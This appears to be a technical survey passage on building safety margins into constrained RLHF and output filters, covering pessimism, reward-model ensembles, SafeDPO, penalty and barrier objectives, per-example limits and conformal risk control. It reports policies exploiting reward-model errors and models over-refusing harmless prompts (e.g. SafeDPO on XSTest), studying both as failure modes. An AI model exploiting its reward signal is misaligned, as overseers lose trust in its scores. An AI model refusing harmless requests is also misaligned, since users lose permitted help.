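Zhu, Jordan and Jiao brought pessimism to RLHF in 2023. Their work gave the first guarantees for policies trained on a finite number of comparisons, assuming a linear reward, according to *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026). *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes such bounds as strong but rarely applicable, partly because uncertainty formulas like the one above offer little practical guidance for modern language models.

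When the data are comparisons, the matrix is built from the differences between the two responses' features in each pair. A feature that never differs within a pair contributes nothing, however often it occurs. For example, if both responses in every pair are in English, the comparisons contain no information about how switching language affects harm.

The margin also grows steeply with the range of the scores. If the scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the main term in Latham and Moharrami's margin is proportional to $2+e^{2B}+e^{-2B}$, which is about 10 for $B=1$ and 400 for $B=3$. As with heavy-tailed costs, this is because comparisons provide little information about the size of large differences.

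Most work on pessimism for language models applies it only to reward, to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. This work does not test a safety limit.

### Ensembles of reward models

A neural network has no simple counterpart to $\Lambda$, so developers often train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, compare three common ways of combining the scores: the mean, the worst score, and the mean with a penalty proportional to the variance. They derive all three from one formula. Written for costs instead of rewards, it is

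$$\tilde C=\beta\log\big(\text{average of }e^{C_i/\beta}\big)$$

where $C_i$ is the score from model $i$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. For very large $\beta$ the result is the mean, and as $\beta$ approaches 0 it becomes the highest cost. If the scores are normally distributed, it is exactly the mean plus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

Suppose four cost models give a response −2 and a fifth gives it 3.

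| Rule | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1 | −1 |
| Exact formula | 1.42 | 2.20 |
| Mean plus variance penalty | 1.5 | 4 |
| Highest cost | 3 | 3 |

With a limit of 0, only the mean lets the response pass. At $\beta=0.5$ the variance penalty gives a cost of 4, which is higher than any of the five models' estimates. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate. With five models, though, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%, and reducing that to 10% would take about 200 models.

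Their paper is purely theoretical, and its default penalty is not tied to a failure probability. In the medication example, the variances of the two estimates are 0.0025 and 0.25. With $\beta=1$ the penalties are 0.001 and 0.125, so the rule would choose style B, and it would reject B only if $\beta$ were below about 0.16. A team that wants 95% confidence has to set the penalty for that purpose rather than take it from the drift penalty.

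The larger problem is that ensemble members can make the same mistakes. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Eisenstein and others in which ensembles shared failure modes, and taking the worst score could do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble was small or its members were correlated. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the variance among their scores is on average only a quarter of the true error variance, so a margin based on their spread would be about half as wide as it should be. If all members learned from annotators who overlooked the same kind of harm, they may agree perfectly, which would make the margin zero.

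The team can use human labels to check whether disagreement within the ensemble of cost models predicts their errors. It can sort the labelled responses by disagreement and compare the models' error rates in the top and bottom groups. If the rates are similar, the uncertainty term is penalizing responses that the models are no more likely to get wrong than the rest.

### Best-of-N selection

Pessimism can also work without retraining the policy. In *best-of-N* selection, a model writes $N$ responses to a prompt and a reward model picks one. A larger $N$ gives more chances of a good response, but also more chances of one that the reward model overrates.

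In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize unusual responses. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's prediction error is low for familiar kinds of response and tends to be high for unusual ones. They subtract a multiple of this error from each response's reward and select the response with the highest result.

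In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). The small network learned only from responses to GSM8K training questions. The figures below are accuracies with 512 responses per question.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
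| Low prediction error only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

When responses were chosen by reward alone, GSM8K accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% as $N$ grew. The combined rule peaked at 82.6% and lost only 1.5 points. But choosing the most typical response without the reward model did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding atypical responses, and on the less familiar questions this reward model made results worse.

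In a separate comparison on GSM8K with 512 responses, accuracy rose with the strength of the penalty. On a scale where 0 means reward only and 1 means prediction error only, accuracy was 72.5% at 0.2, 76.0% at 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. Yu and colleagues also prove that the method improves on ordinary best-of-N in a simplified linear setting, but a developer cannot use the proof to choose the penalty's strength.

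When applied to harm, this method gives almost no penalty to harmful answers that the policy produces often. The small network learns from the policy's own typical responses, whether or not people have labelled anything like them, so frequent answers count as familiar. For a safety margin, it would be better to train the network on the responses that annotators labelled for harm, so that a low error indicates that similar responses have been labelled.

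Liu and colleagues construct confidence intervals for learned scores, assuming a linear reward, and propose choosing the response whose interval has the highest lower bound. They prove that the expected shortfall from the best choice falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

### Direct preference optimization

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred responses more probable relative to the reference model. It has no separate reward model, so there is no explicit reward from which to subtract uncertainty. Barla and colleagues introduce pessimism differently in a method called PEPO. They split the comparisons into $L$ parts and train a separate adapter on each. After adjusting the resulting policies to a common scale, they combine them by giving each response a probability proportional to the lowest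 that any policy assigns it, so a response remains likely only if every policy gives it a relatively high probability.

The theory measures coverage with a single number. For one prompt, if $\pi^*(y)$ is the probability that a comparison policy gives response $y$ and $\pi_{\text{data}}(y)$ is that response's share of the dataset, the number is

$$C^*=\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}$$

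$C^*$ is 1.1 for a policy that always gives a response making up 90% of the data, and 1,000 for one that always gives a response making up 0.1%. The guarantee for PEPO depends on $C^*$ for the policy it is compared with, but guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on the largest $C^*$ of any policy. A few rare responses can therefore make the DPO guarantee useless even if the data cover the best policy well.

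AlpacaEval 2 is a set of general instructions on which an automated judge compares two models' answers. In this test, ordinary DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. Barla and colleagues also compared PEPO with two other pessimistic methods, taking each at its best point in training. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons and the others won 70.7% and 69.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%.

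PEPO's results levelled off with three ensemble members for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Adding more made the results worse for two of the models, because each member had less data to learn from. Even for a toy problem with one prompt, two possible responses and a 5% failure probability, the theorem requires 16 members. It also assumes a finite list of prompts and responses, and its bound grows with the length of that list. The experiments show that the method is useful, but the guarantee does not cover the models tested.

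### Adding uncertainty to a safety cost

Latham and Moharrami study a constrained problem with two sources of preference comparisons for the same responses, either two groups of people or two kinds of label. One source defines the reward to maximize, and the other defines a second reward whose average must stay above a minimum. With the sign reversed, the second reward is a learned cost with an upper limit.

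If the optimizer uses the estimates as they are, the theory allows the true average to fall below the minimum by up to $\varepsilon$ plus a term that shrinks with more training steps, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the reward model could have on any response. A conservative version raises the minimum by $\varepsilon$ and so meets the true requirement with probability at least $1-\delta$. If it cannot find a policy that meets the raised minimum, it stops and certifies nothing. It is certain to find such a policy if the bounds hold and some policy's true average exceeds the original minimum by more than $2\varepsilon$.

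This certified version gives up the main advantage of pessimism. It applies $\varepsilon$, the margin for the worst-covered response, everywhere, so the margin is constant again. Latham and Moharrami also derive a smaller margin that depends on the policy's average features, but the conservative algorithm does not use it.

Their experiment used about 74,000 training comparisons from the Safe RLHF project and let the policy choose between the two recorded responses to each prompt. The policy was trained to maximize safety, with a required helpfulness score of −0.647. The starting policy scored −0.887 on helpfulness, and the trained policy scored −0.648 on the training prompts and −0.629 on the test prompts. The average safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. The experiment used the same learned rewards for training and evaluation, so the results do not show whether people would have found the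 responses safer or helpful enough.

The experiment did not include the conservative version, which would probably have certified nothing. The most helpful choice available for every prompt would have scored about −0.54, so no margin above 0.10 could have been met. The fitted reward weights had a norm of about 116, and with $B$ that large, the basic formula for $\varepsilon$ gives its maximum value, $2B$, or about 232.

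Work outside language models applies pessimism to safety costs more directly. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism and Reward Optimism*, consider an algorithm that learns by acting and must keep its expected cost within a budget in every episode. It adds two terms to each estimated cost, one for noise in the observed costs and one for uncertainty about what an action leads to. It starts from a baseline policy that is known to be safe. The proven upper bound on the total reward lost while learning is proportional to

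$$\frac{1}{\text{budget}-\text{baseline's cost}}$$

If the baseline uses 90% of the budget instead of 50%, the bound becomes five times as large. This does not prove that learning is always slower near the limit, but we can expect it to be, because certifying even the baseline requires a margin no larger than the gap between its cost and the budget. Since margins shrink with $1/\sqrt n$, halving the gap requires four times as much data. If a team's reference model only just meets its harm limit, pessimism will therefore probably reject almost every change until the team has many more labels.

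*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses the baseline, a safe policy, as a fallback for robots. The algorithm predicts the cost of handing control back to the safe policy and adds a penalty for uncertainty. It hands control back before this total and the cost already accumulated together reach the budget. For a language model, the fallback could be a refusal or an answer from the reference model. If it were a refusal, a large uncertainty penalty would directly cause over-refusal.

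### The dispute over whether pessimism is best

Jin and colleagues prove that pessimism is close to optimal in the worst case. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that this does not single it out. They study rules that choose the option with the highest value of

$$\text{average observed reward}+\frac{a}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples for that option. A negative $a$ is pessimistic, a positive $a$ is optimistic, and $a=0$ ignores uncertainty. For every $a$ within a certain range on either side of zero, the worst-case loss is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. The least-covered option determines the worst case, and no rule can make up for the missing data.

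The rules perform differently on individual problems. Pessimism does well when the dataset contains many examples of at least one good option, as it would if a competent policy had produced the data. When the data cover all the bad options and hardly any good ones, optimism does well because it picks something untried. Xiao and colleagues prove that whichever rule a team chooses, there are problems where another does better by an arbitrarily large factor.

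They still find reasons to favour pessimism. If there are ten options and a random five of them have plentiful data, pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism at least 99.6% of the time, and simulations with many options gave similar results. Pessimism is also nearly optimal if the loss on each problem is measured relative to the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. That criterion favours pessimism by design, so this result explains when pessimism helps but does not prove that a team should adopt it.

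The dispute matters less for a safety limit. Xiao and colleagues measure lost reward, so missing a good option counts as much as choosing a bad one. Exceeding a safety limit, however, is a failure, while staying further below it than necessary is only a missed opportunity. A team therefore has good reason to add a margin for uncertainty to the estimated cost, whether or not it subtracts one from the estimated reward. The algorithm by Yu, Lee and colleagues uses pessimistic costs and optimistic rewards, but the optimism is workable only because the algorithm goes on to observe the results.

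More recent evidence suggests that caution can backfire. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three strengths of the drift penalty. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models, while tracking its accuracy on GSM8K. They measured damage by adding up how far the normalized reward rose above the normalized accuracy. The total was 31.1 with the weakest penalty, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest. They conclude that more conservative training makes a model more prone to exploit the reward model later.

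The evidence for this is weak. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with $p<0.05$, but three values can be ordered in only six ways, so a perfect rising order would occur by chance one time in six. Their explanation is that a stronger penalty makes responses less varied, which the paper states as a proposition. But both the proof sketch and the fuller proof in the appendix reach the opposite result, that variety stays the same or increases. The measured variety was almost identical in all three versions.

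The damage measure is also doubtful. It ignores negative gaps, and the version with the weakest penalty had gaps as low as −3 million. Gaps that large probably come from dividing by an initial accuracy of almost zero. If so, that version's low damage score may be an artefact of the formula.

Even if the result were solid, it would concern a different kind of caution, because a drift penalty keeps the policy near the reference model regardless of how many labels there are, whereas a pessimistic margin depends on the labels. An experiment on whether pessimistic margins backfire would have to vary the uncertainty term, repeat each setting several times, and have people label the resulting responses for harm.

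## Building the margin into the fine-tuning objective

A margin changes a model's behaviour only if it is part of the training objective, where it can go in several places. In the table, $J$ is the average reward minus the drift penalty, $C$ is the average cost and $L$ is the limit.

| Where the margin enters | What training does | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter limit | Maximizes $J$ subject to $C\le L-m$ | Margin $m$ |
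| Offset in a preference loss | Favours safe responses over unsafe ones by an extra $\Delta$ | Offset $\Delta$ |
| Fixed penalty | Maximizes $J-w\max(C-L,\,0)$ | Weight $w$ |
| Barrier | Maximizes $J+\eta\log(L-C)$ | Strength $\eta$ |
| Limit for each example | Maximizes $J$ subject to $C_i\le L$ for every training example $i$ | Limit $L$, and any leeway for hard examples |

Only the first option sets the margin in the same units as the limit. With the others, the team has to work out or measure how the chosen number affects the harm rate.

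### A stricter limit, and why training overshoots it

The most direct option keeps Safe RLHF's moving multiplier and lowers its target, as HC-RLHF's inflated constraint does. After each batch, the algorithm sets

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\gamma\,(\hat C+m-L)\big)$$

where $\hat C$ is the estimated average cost and $\gamma$ is a step size. The resulting harm rate depends on how widely the costs spread. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 and the limit is 0, a policy that just meets a margin of 3 has 23% of its responses above 0. A margin of 6 reduces this to 7%.

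The multiplier rises while the cost is above its target, so it peaks when the cost gets back down to the target. The strong penalty then pushes the cost lower than necessary. The multiplier falls until the cost climbs back to the target, and by then the penalty is too weak to keep the cost from rising above the target again.

Li and colleagues, who warned about this oscillation, show that it can grow. Suppose one update changes $x$ to increase the product $xy$, while another changes $y$ to reduce it. The solution is $x=y=0$, but with a step size of 0.1, each pair of updates moves the variables 0.5% further from it. In their second example, which is closer to fine-tuning, a model chooses between two responses. The harmful one earns 1 more unit of reward but may be chosen at most 30% of the time. The reference model already chooses it 30% of the time, so the best policy is the reference model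 itself, with $\lambda=1$. Ordinary updates kept circling this solution without reaching it.

The swings can be large in a language model too. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes a moving-multiplier method as a baseline. When that method trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 43.5% of the policies it produced were over the limit, the worst by 0.51. Keeping every policy within the limit would have required a margin of about 0.51.

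Li and colleagues damp the oscillation by extrapolating. If the cost exceeded its target by 3 at the previous step and by 2 now, they update the multiplier as if the excess were already 1. They prove that the final policy approaches the exact solution at a geometric rate if training can reach any distribution over responses. For a neural network, they prove only that the policy gets within a distance of the solution that depends on the errors in each update. In their language-model test, they chose large step sizes to destabilize the ordinary method and scored the results with learned reward and cost models.

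Du and colleagues run DPO on helpfulness comparisons and use the resulting model as the source of reward information, so they don't need to train a separate reward model. They prove bounds on the lost reward and on how far the cost exceeds the limit. These bounds depend on how well the comparisons cover the relevant responses, unless the algorithm can collect new comparisons as it trains.

Convergence doesn't supply a margin, though. Even a perfectly stable algorithm needs a target below the limit to allow for errors in the cost.

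### SafeDPO: an offset in the preference loss

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the demand that Safe RLHF set aside, that every response should be safe. Their method needs no cost model, only comparisons for helpfulness and a safe-or-unsafe label for each response. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two. If both are unsafe, they discard the pair. They then run DPO, and for each pair with one safe and one unsafe response they use the loss

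$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_{\text{safe}})-r(y_{\text{unsafe}})\,]-\Delta\big),\qquad r(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty.

Kim and colleagues call $\Delta$ a safety margin, but they prove that it leaves the ideal solution unchanged. That solution already gives unsafe responses a probability of zero, so requiring a bigger gap has no effect on it. $\Delta$ changes how strongly training pushes safe and unsafe responses apart. The push starts at strength $\sigma(\Delta)$, which is 0.5 with no offset, 0.88 for $\Delta=2$ and 0.993 for $\Delta=5$. Larger offsets can hardly strengthen the first steps any further, but they keep the push near full strength for longer.

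The resulting harm rate depends heavily on the rest of the training. Kim and colleagues added the offset to ordinary DPO and used three kinds of comparison. The figures are the share of responses that a cost model scored as harmful.

| Comparisons used | $\Delta=0$ | $\Delta=2$ | $\Delta=5$ | $\Delta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful response preferred | 61.4% | 56.3% | 50.5% | 48.4% |
| Same, but only pairs whose preferred response is safe | 49.5% | 44.0% | 39.5% | 37.9% |
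| More harmless response preferred | 23.2% | 13.8% | 9.9% | 6.1% |

With SafeDPO, 2.8% of responses were harmful at an offset of $\Delta=10$, and the harm rate stayed low for every offset from 0 to 20. An offset of 50 made the model less helpful. But *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) reports that when SafeDPO was run from a different starting model, about 53% of responses were harmful at $\Delta=10$, according to the same cost model. A team therefore cannot copy a value of $\Delta$ from a paper and expect the same harm rate.

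The guarantee of no harmful responses applies to the ideal solution, with correct labels and unlimited data. The trained model did not achieve this. Human annotators judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe, about the same as the 93.2% for Safe RLHF. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts containing alarming words, SafeDPO gave no harmful responses to the unsafe prompts but fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF.

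### A fixed penalty

A constant weight on cost avoids the oscillation, but the result can be very sensitive to the weight. In the two-response example, with the original drift penalty of 0.05, the harmful share is 30% at a weight of 1, 76% at 0.9 and 5.5% at 1.1. The effect of a given weight can also differ greatly between methods. When Kim and colleagues tested two related preference-based methods, 12% of responses were harmful with PeCAN at a weight of 1.0, and 55% were harmful with MoCAN at 0.9.

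Pandit and colleagues reduce this sensitivity in Certifiable Safe RLHF by switching the penalty off whenever the average cost is within the limit. They prove that if the weight $w$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. They argue that a policy with a larger excess would lose more than $R_{\max}$ to the penalty and score below zero, while a policy within the limit scores at least zero. The last claim holds only if rewards are never negative. If they can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, as the theorem's wording allows, the weight has to be twice as large.

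With rewards from 0 to 10, a weight of 30 guarantees only that the excess is at most 0.33, on a cost scale from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 would require a weight of 1,000. In the ideal problem, though, a much smaller weight is enough. Any weight above the shadow price brings the average cost down to the limit, because extra harm then adds more penalty than reward. A team can estimate the shadow price by training with a moving multiplier and noting the value it hovers around.

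However large the penalty weight $w$ is, it doesn't push the ideal policy's average cost below the limit. In practice, noise creates an unintended margin. The algorithm applies the penalty whenever a batch's average cost is above the limit, so the policy settles roughly where the share of such batches equals the shadow price divided by $w$. If $w$ is ten times the shadow price, about 10% of batches are over the limit, which puts the true average about 1.3 standard errors of the batch average below the limit. Smaller batches are noisier, so they widen this margin.

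Pandit and colleagues found that weights from 3 to 10 left many responses to jailbreaks unsafe. A weight of 30 made every response safe according to their cost model, but also much less helpful. To separate the effects of their new objective and their new cost model, they trained four policies and had people judge the responses.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
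| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Moving multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty alone raised safety by about 6 points, and the cost model alone by about 11. Both gains may be smaller on other prompts, since the test prompts came from the collection that Pandit and colleagues built for the new cost model. The word "certifiable" applies to the average learned cost of the exact best policy. It doesn't cover errors in the cost model or a training run that stops short of the optimum.

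### A barrier near the limit

The barrier method in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* aims to keep every policy tried during training within the limit, including the slightly altered copies it uses to find out which changes help. The term $\eta\log(L-C)$ acts like a multiplier of $\eta/(L-C)$, which grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit. The policy settles where this equals the shadow price, so it ends up about

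$$\frac{\eta}{\text{shadow price}}$$

below the limit. With $\eta=0.1$ and a shadow price of 2, the margin is 0.05. The barrier therefore creates a real margin, but its size depends on a price that the team doesn't know in advance.

At each step, the algorithm generates fresh responses and asks several evaluators whether each one is safe. It converts their answers into an estimated distance from the limit, subtracts a confidence width, and uses the result in the barrier. It also shortens the step so that no update can use more than half of the remaining distance.

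The paper proves that all the policies stay within the limit with probability at least $1-T\delta$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\delta$ is the failure probability of each step. For 95% confidence over 2,000 steps, $\delta$ has to be 0.0025%. The proof needs a starting policy that is known to be safe, evaluators whose answers follow a known formula, and known bounds on how fast the cost can change. With the right settings, the final policy is close to the best one, but halving the reward gap between them can take about 256 times as many human judgements.

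In a small simulated problem with three limits, the barrier method never broke a limit in ten runs of 2,000 steps, whereas 67% to 69% of the baseline's policies did. This is good evidence for the method but not for the guarantee. With 2,048 responses per step, 64 evaluators for each response and $\delta=5\%$, the paper's formula gives a confidence width of more than 1,000, while the starting policy was 0.26 to 0.52 inside its limits. The algorithm could not have started with so large a width, so the experiment must have used a smaller one.

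The Qwen test also produced no violations in three runs. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the baseline that kept breaking the limit. However, training adjusted only eight parameters, and each run used about 79 million simulated safety judgements. The same cost model generated those judgements and evaluated the policies, so the test could not reveal harm that the cost model missed.

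### A separate limit for each example

Hounie and colleagues replace the limit on the average with a separate limit for each training example. Each example has its own multiplier, which rises only while that example breaks its limit, so good results on easy prompts cannot offset failures on hard ones. In their safety test, they set a minimum probability of a refusal for each harmful prompt and a maximum for each harmless one. If the model meets a 90% minimum, it responds to any harmful training prompt with something other than that refusal at most 10% of the time. This doesn't bound the harm rate on new prompts, and they leave such bounds outside the scope of their paper.

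Some limits may be impossible to meet, for example because a label is wrong. A relaxed version lets example $i$ exceed its limit by $u_i$, with a penalty of $b\,u_i^2$. At the solution, $u_i=\lambda_i/(2b)$, so the examples whose limits are hardest to meet get the most leeway. The relaxation loosens the constraint, so a team that wants a safety margin still has to tighten the limits.

The experiments compare several of these approaches on the same task. The drift column shows how far each model moved from a helpful reference model on ordinary instructions. A cost model scored harmlessness on held-out prompts.

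| Method | Harmless responses | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO, $\Delta=10$ | 47% ± 30 | 1 ± 1 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 5 | 71% ± 9 | 1.9 ± 0.8 |
| Average limit of −0.32 | 53% ± 10 | 0.37 ± 0.04 |
| Average limit of −0.24 | 78% ± 30 | 5 ± 1 |
| Limit for each example | 96% ± 2 | 0.2 ± 0.08 |
| Relaxed limits, $b=20$ | 77% ± 2 | 0.12 ± 0.01 |

Separate limits produced the safest model, with less drift than any method that used a single weight, offset or average limit. The results also varied far less between runs.

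Another test, in which a model ranked search results, checked whether a stricter average limit could work as well as separate limits. Tightening the average limit improved the typical example but hardly affected the worst ones, and a larger fixed penalty hardly affected them either. The worst 5% of violations averaged 2.4 with separate limits, 120 with an average limit and 105 with a fixed penalty. Increasing the margin on the average may therefore do little for a team mainly concerned about a few prompts on which the model fails badly.

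### Why a margin goes stale

Because of the selection effect, a margin for cost model error can become too small as the policy changes. Suppose the cost model misses one style of harmful answer, which makes up 0.1% of the reference model's responses. A margin of 0.1 percentage points covers this error. But training rewards that style and the cost model doesn't penalize it, so it may grow to 2% of responses while the measured harm rate falls.

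The coverage number $C^*$, which pessimistic methods use, gives an upper bound on how much worse the error can get. If we calculate it with the reference model's probabilities in place of the dataset's, then

$$\text{average error on the new policy}\;\le\;\text{typical error on the reference model}\times\sqrt{C^*}$$

where the typical error is the root mean square. If training raises one response from 0.1% to 50%, $C^*$ is about 250, and the bound is 16 times the original error. Pandit and colleagues allow for model error when they analyse choosing among several sampled responses, but they too limit its size only on the reference model's responses.

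Kim and colleagues found signs of this problem in Safe RLHF. It had by far the best average helpfulness and harmlessness when they scored its responses with reward and cost models almost identical to those used to train it. The lead did not hold up when other learned judges or GPT-4 scored the responses.

### Updating the margin during training

A team can keep the margin current by measuring the cost model's error again as the policy changes:

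1. Before training, reserve a pool of prompts for interim checks, separate from those for the final test.
2. At regular intervals, or whenever the policy has drifted by a set amount since the last check, generate fresh responses to some of these prompts and score them.
3. Have people label the flagged responses and a random sample of those the cost model passed.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the share of harmful responses that the cost model missed.
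5. Subtract this bound from the harm limit, and continue training with the result as the new limit on the flagged share.

Suppose the harm limit is 1% and people confirm that nearly all flagged responses are harmful. Before training, they check 2,000 responses that the cost model passed and find no harm. The exact 95% upper bound on missed harm is 0.15%, so training may allow the cost model to flag up to 0.85% of responses. A later check finds 4 harmful responses among 2,000 that the cost model passed, which raises the bound to 0.46% and lowers the limit on flagged responses to 0.54%. If the team had labelled 8,000 responses and found harm at the same rate, in 16 of them, the bound would be 0.30% and the limit 0.70%. Labelling more responses can therefore raise the limit even when the rate of missed harm is unchanged.

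The flagged share also has sampling error, which the team should add to the margin if the sample is small. If training uses a limit on average cost, the team can lower that limit until the flagged share meets its target. Lowering it gradually is best, because a moving multiplier takes time to respond and a sudden change can make it oscillate again.

The team can also use the new labels to retrain the cost model, as in the dead-zone method for simulated robots. The old error estimate then no longer applies, and the team must make a new one from labels it didn't use for retraining. The interim bounds also stop being valid as the policy changes, so they can guide training but cannot replace the final test of the finished model.

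## Calibrating a threshold after training: conformal risk control

After training, a team can make a model safer without changing its weights. The simplest way is to score each response with the cost model and send the user a refusal instead if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more harmful responses but also blocks more harmless ones. The threshold can also include a safety margin. For example, withholding every response that scores above −2, instead of above 0, still catches harmful responses that the cost model scores up to 2 points too low.

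Conformal methods use held-out labelled data to set the threshold, and their guarantees hold even if the cost model is poor. The guarantees do require the held-out examples and the next example from a user to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition, but it fails if users start asking about different things after the held-out prompts are collected.

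### Split conformal prediction

Suppose people rate the severity of 99 responses on the cost model's scale, and the team records the error for each response, which is how far the rating exceeds the model's score. If a new response is exchangeable with these 99 and there are no ties, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 10% chance of being among the ten largest. A margin equal to the 90th-smallest of the 99 known errors therefore has a 90% chance of covering the new error.

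This method is *split conformal prediction*. With $n$ calibration examples and a tolerance of $\alpha$, the margin is the $k$-th smallest error, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up. "Split" refers to keeping the calibration examples separate from those used to train the cost model. The argument uses only the ranks of the errors, so it works for any cost model, although a worse one needs a wider margin.

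### The rule of conformal risk control

Often a team has only safe-or-harmful labels, and wants to limit the harm rate instead of covering errors in a score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to the average of any loss that has a known maximum and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. To calibrate a filter, the team takes these steps:

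1. List the possible thresholds, from the least cautious to the most cautious.
2. Give each held-out example a loss of 1 if the user would receive a harmful response, and 0 otherwise.
3. Calculate the average loss at each threshold.
4. Adjust each average as if one more example had produced the largest possible loss, $B$.
5. Choose the least cautious threshold whose adjusted average is at most the tolerance:

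$$\frac{n\times\text{average loss}+B}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha$$

In the running example, 18 harmful responses in 3,000 give an adjusted figure of 19/3,001, or about 0.63%. With a tolerance of 1%, the team could use a less cautious filter. Suppose the 18 got past a filter with a threshold of 0, and higher thresholds let through the following numbers of harmful responses.

| Withhold responses scoring above | Harmful responses released | Adjusted average |
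|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.63% |
| 1 | 26 | 0.90% |
| 2 | 29 | just under 1.00% |
| 3 | 35 | 1.20% |

The team chooses a threshold of 2. The adjustment adds about 0.03 percentage points to the observed rate, roughly a tenth of the margin that the exact binomial bound adds.

To see why so little is enough, suppose the team had the next user's example and could calibrate on all 3,001 without any adjustment. It would choose a threshold at which their average loss was at most 1%. Since the user's example is equally likely to be any of the 3,001, its expected loss at that threshold would also be at most 1%. The team doesn't actually know this example's loss, so it assumes the largest possible loss. This leads to the same threshold or a more cautious one, where the loss is no higher.

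The rule also keeps the expected loss close to the tolerance. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, if the scores vary continuously and the team can set the threshold anywhere, the expected loss is at least $\alpha-2B/(n+1)$, which is 0.93% here. A 1% tolerance requires at least 99 examples, compared with 299 for a 95% confidence bound. But the loss is zero for every refusal, so the guarantee doesn't limit over-refusal.

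### An average over calibration sets

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expected loss in this guarantee is an average over both the new example and the calibration data. An individual calibration set can therefore give a threshold that is too loose or too strict. With 3,000 independent examples, a 1% tolerance and a continuous choice of threshold, the filter's true harm rate exceeds 1% for about 48% of calibration sets.

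The same thing happens in practice. In one of their tests, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 labelled medical images to keep a model from missing more than 10% of tumour pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were normally distributed, about 45% of the splits were over the limit, although part of the variation between splits comes from checking each one on a finite number of images.

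*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) describes two related methods that give the high-probability guarantee of a confidence bound instead. *Risk-controlling prediction sets* also need a loss that never rises with caution, but *Learn then Test* does not. Learn then Test treats each setting as a hypothesis to test. One version starts with the most cautious setting, tests each in turn with an upper confidence bound, and stops at the first failure. This version needs no Bonferroni correction because it can approve an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe setting in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

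With $\delta=5\%$, the exact bound allows at most 20 harmful responses in 3,000. The team would then keep the threshold of 0, since a threshold of 1 releases 26. A team that calibrates once and releases the model to all its users has more reason to want this stricter guarantee, because it has no later calibrations to balance out an unlucky calibration set. A guarantee on the average is more meaningful for a system that recalibrates often.

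### When more caution can increase the loss

Making a filter stricter never causes more harm if it replaces withheld responses with refusals. If it uses answers from the reference model instead, harm can increase because a replacement may be harmful when the original was not. A stricter filter can also raise the harm rate *among released responses*. If one of 100 released responses is harmful, withholding a harmless one raises the rate from 1/100 to 1/99. The effect of a larger training margin is even less predictable, since the resulting model could be safer on average but worse on some prompts.

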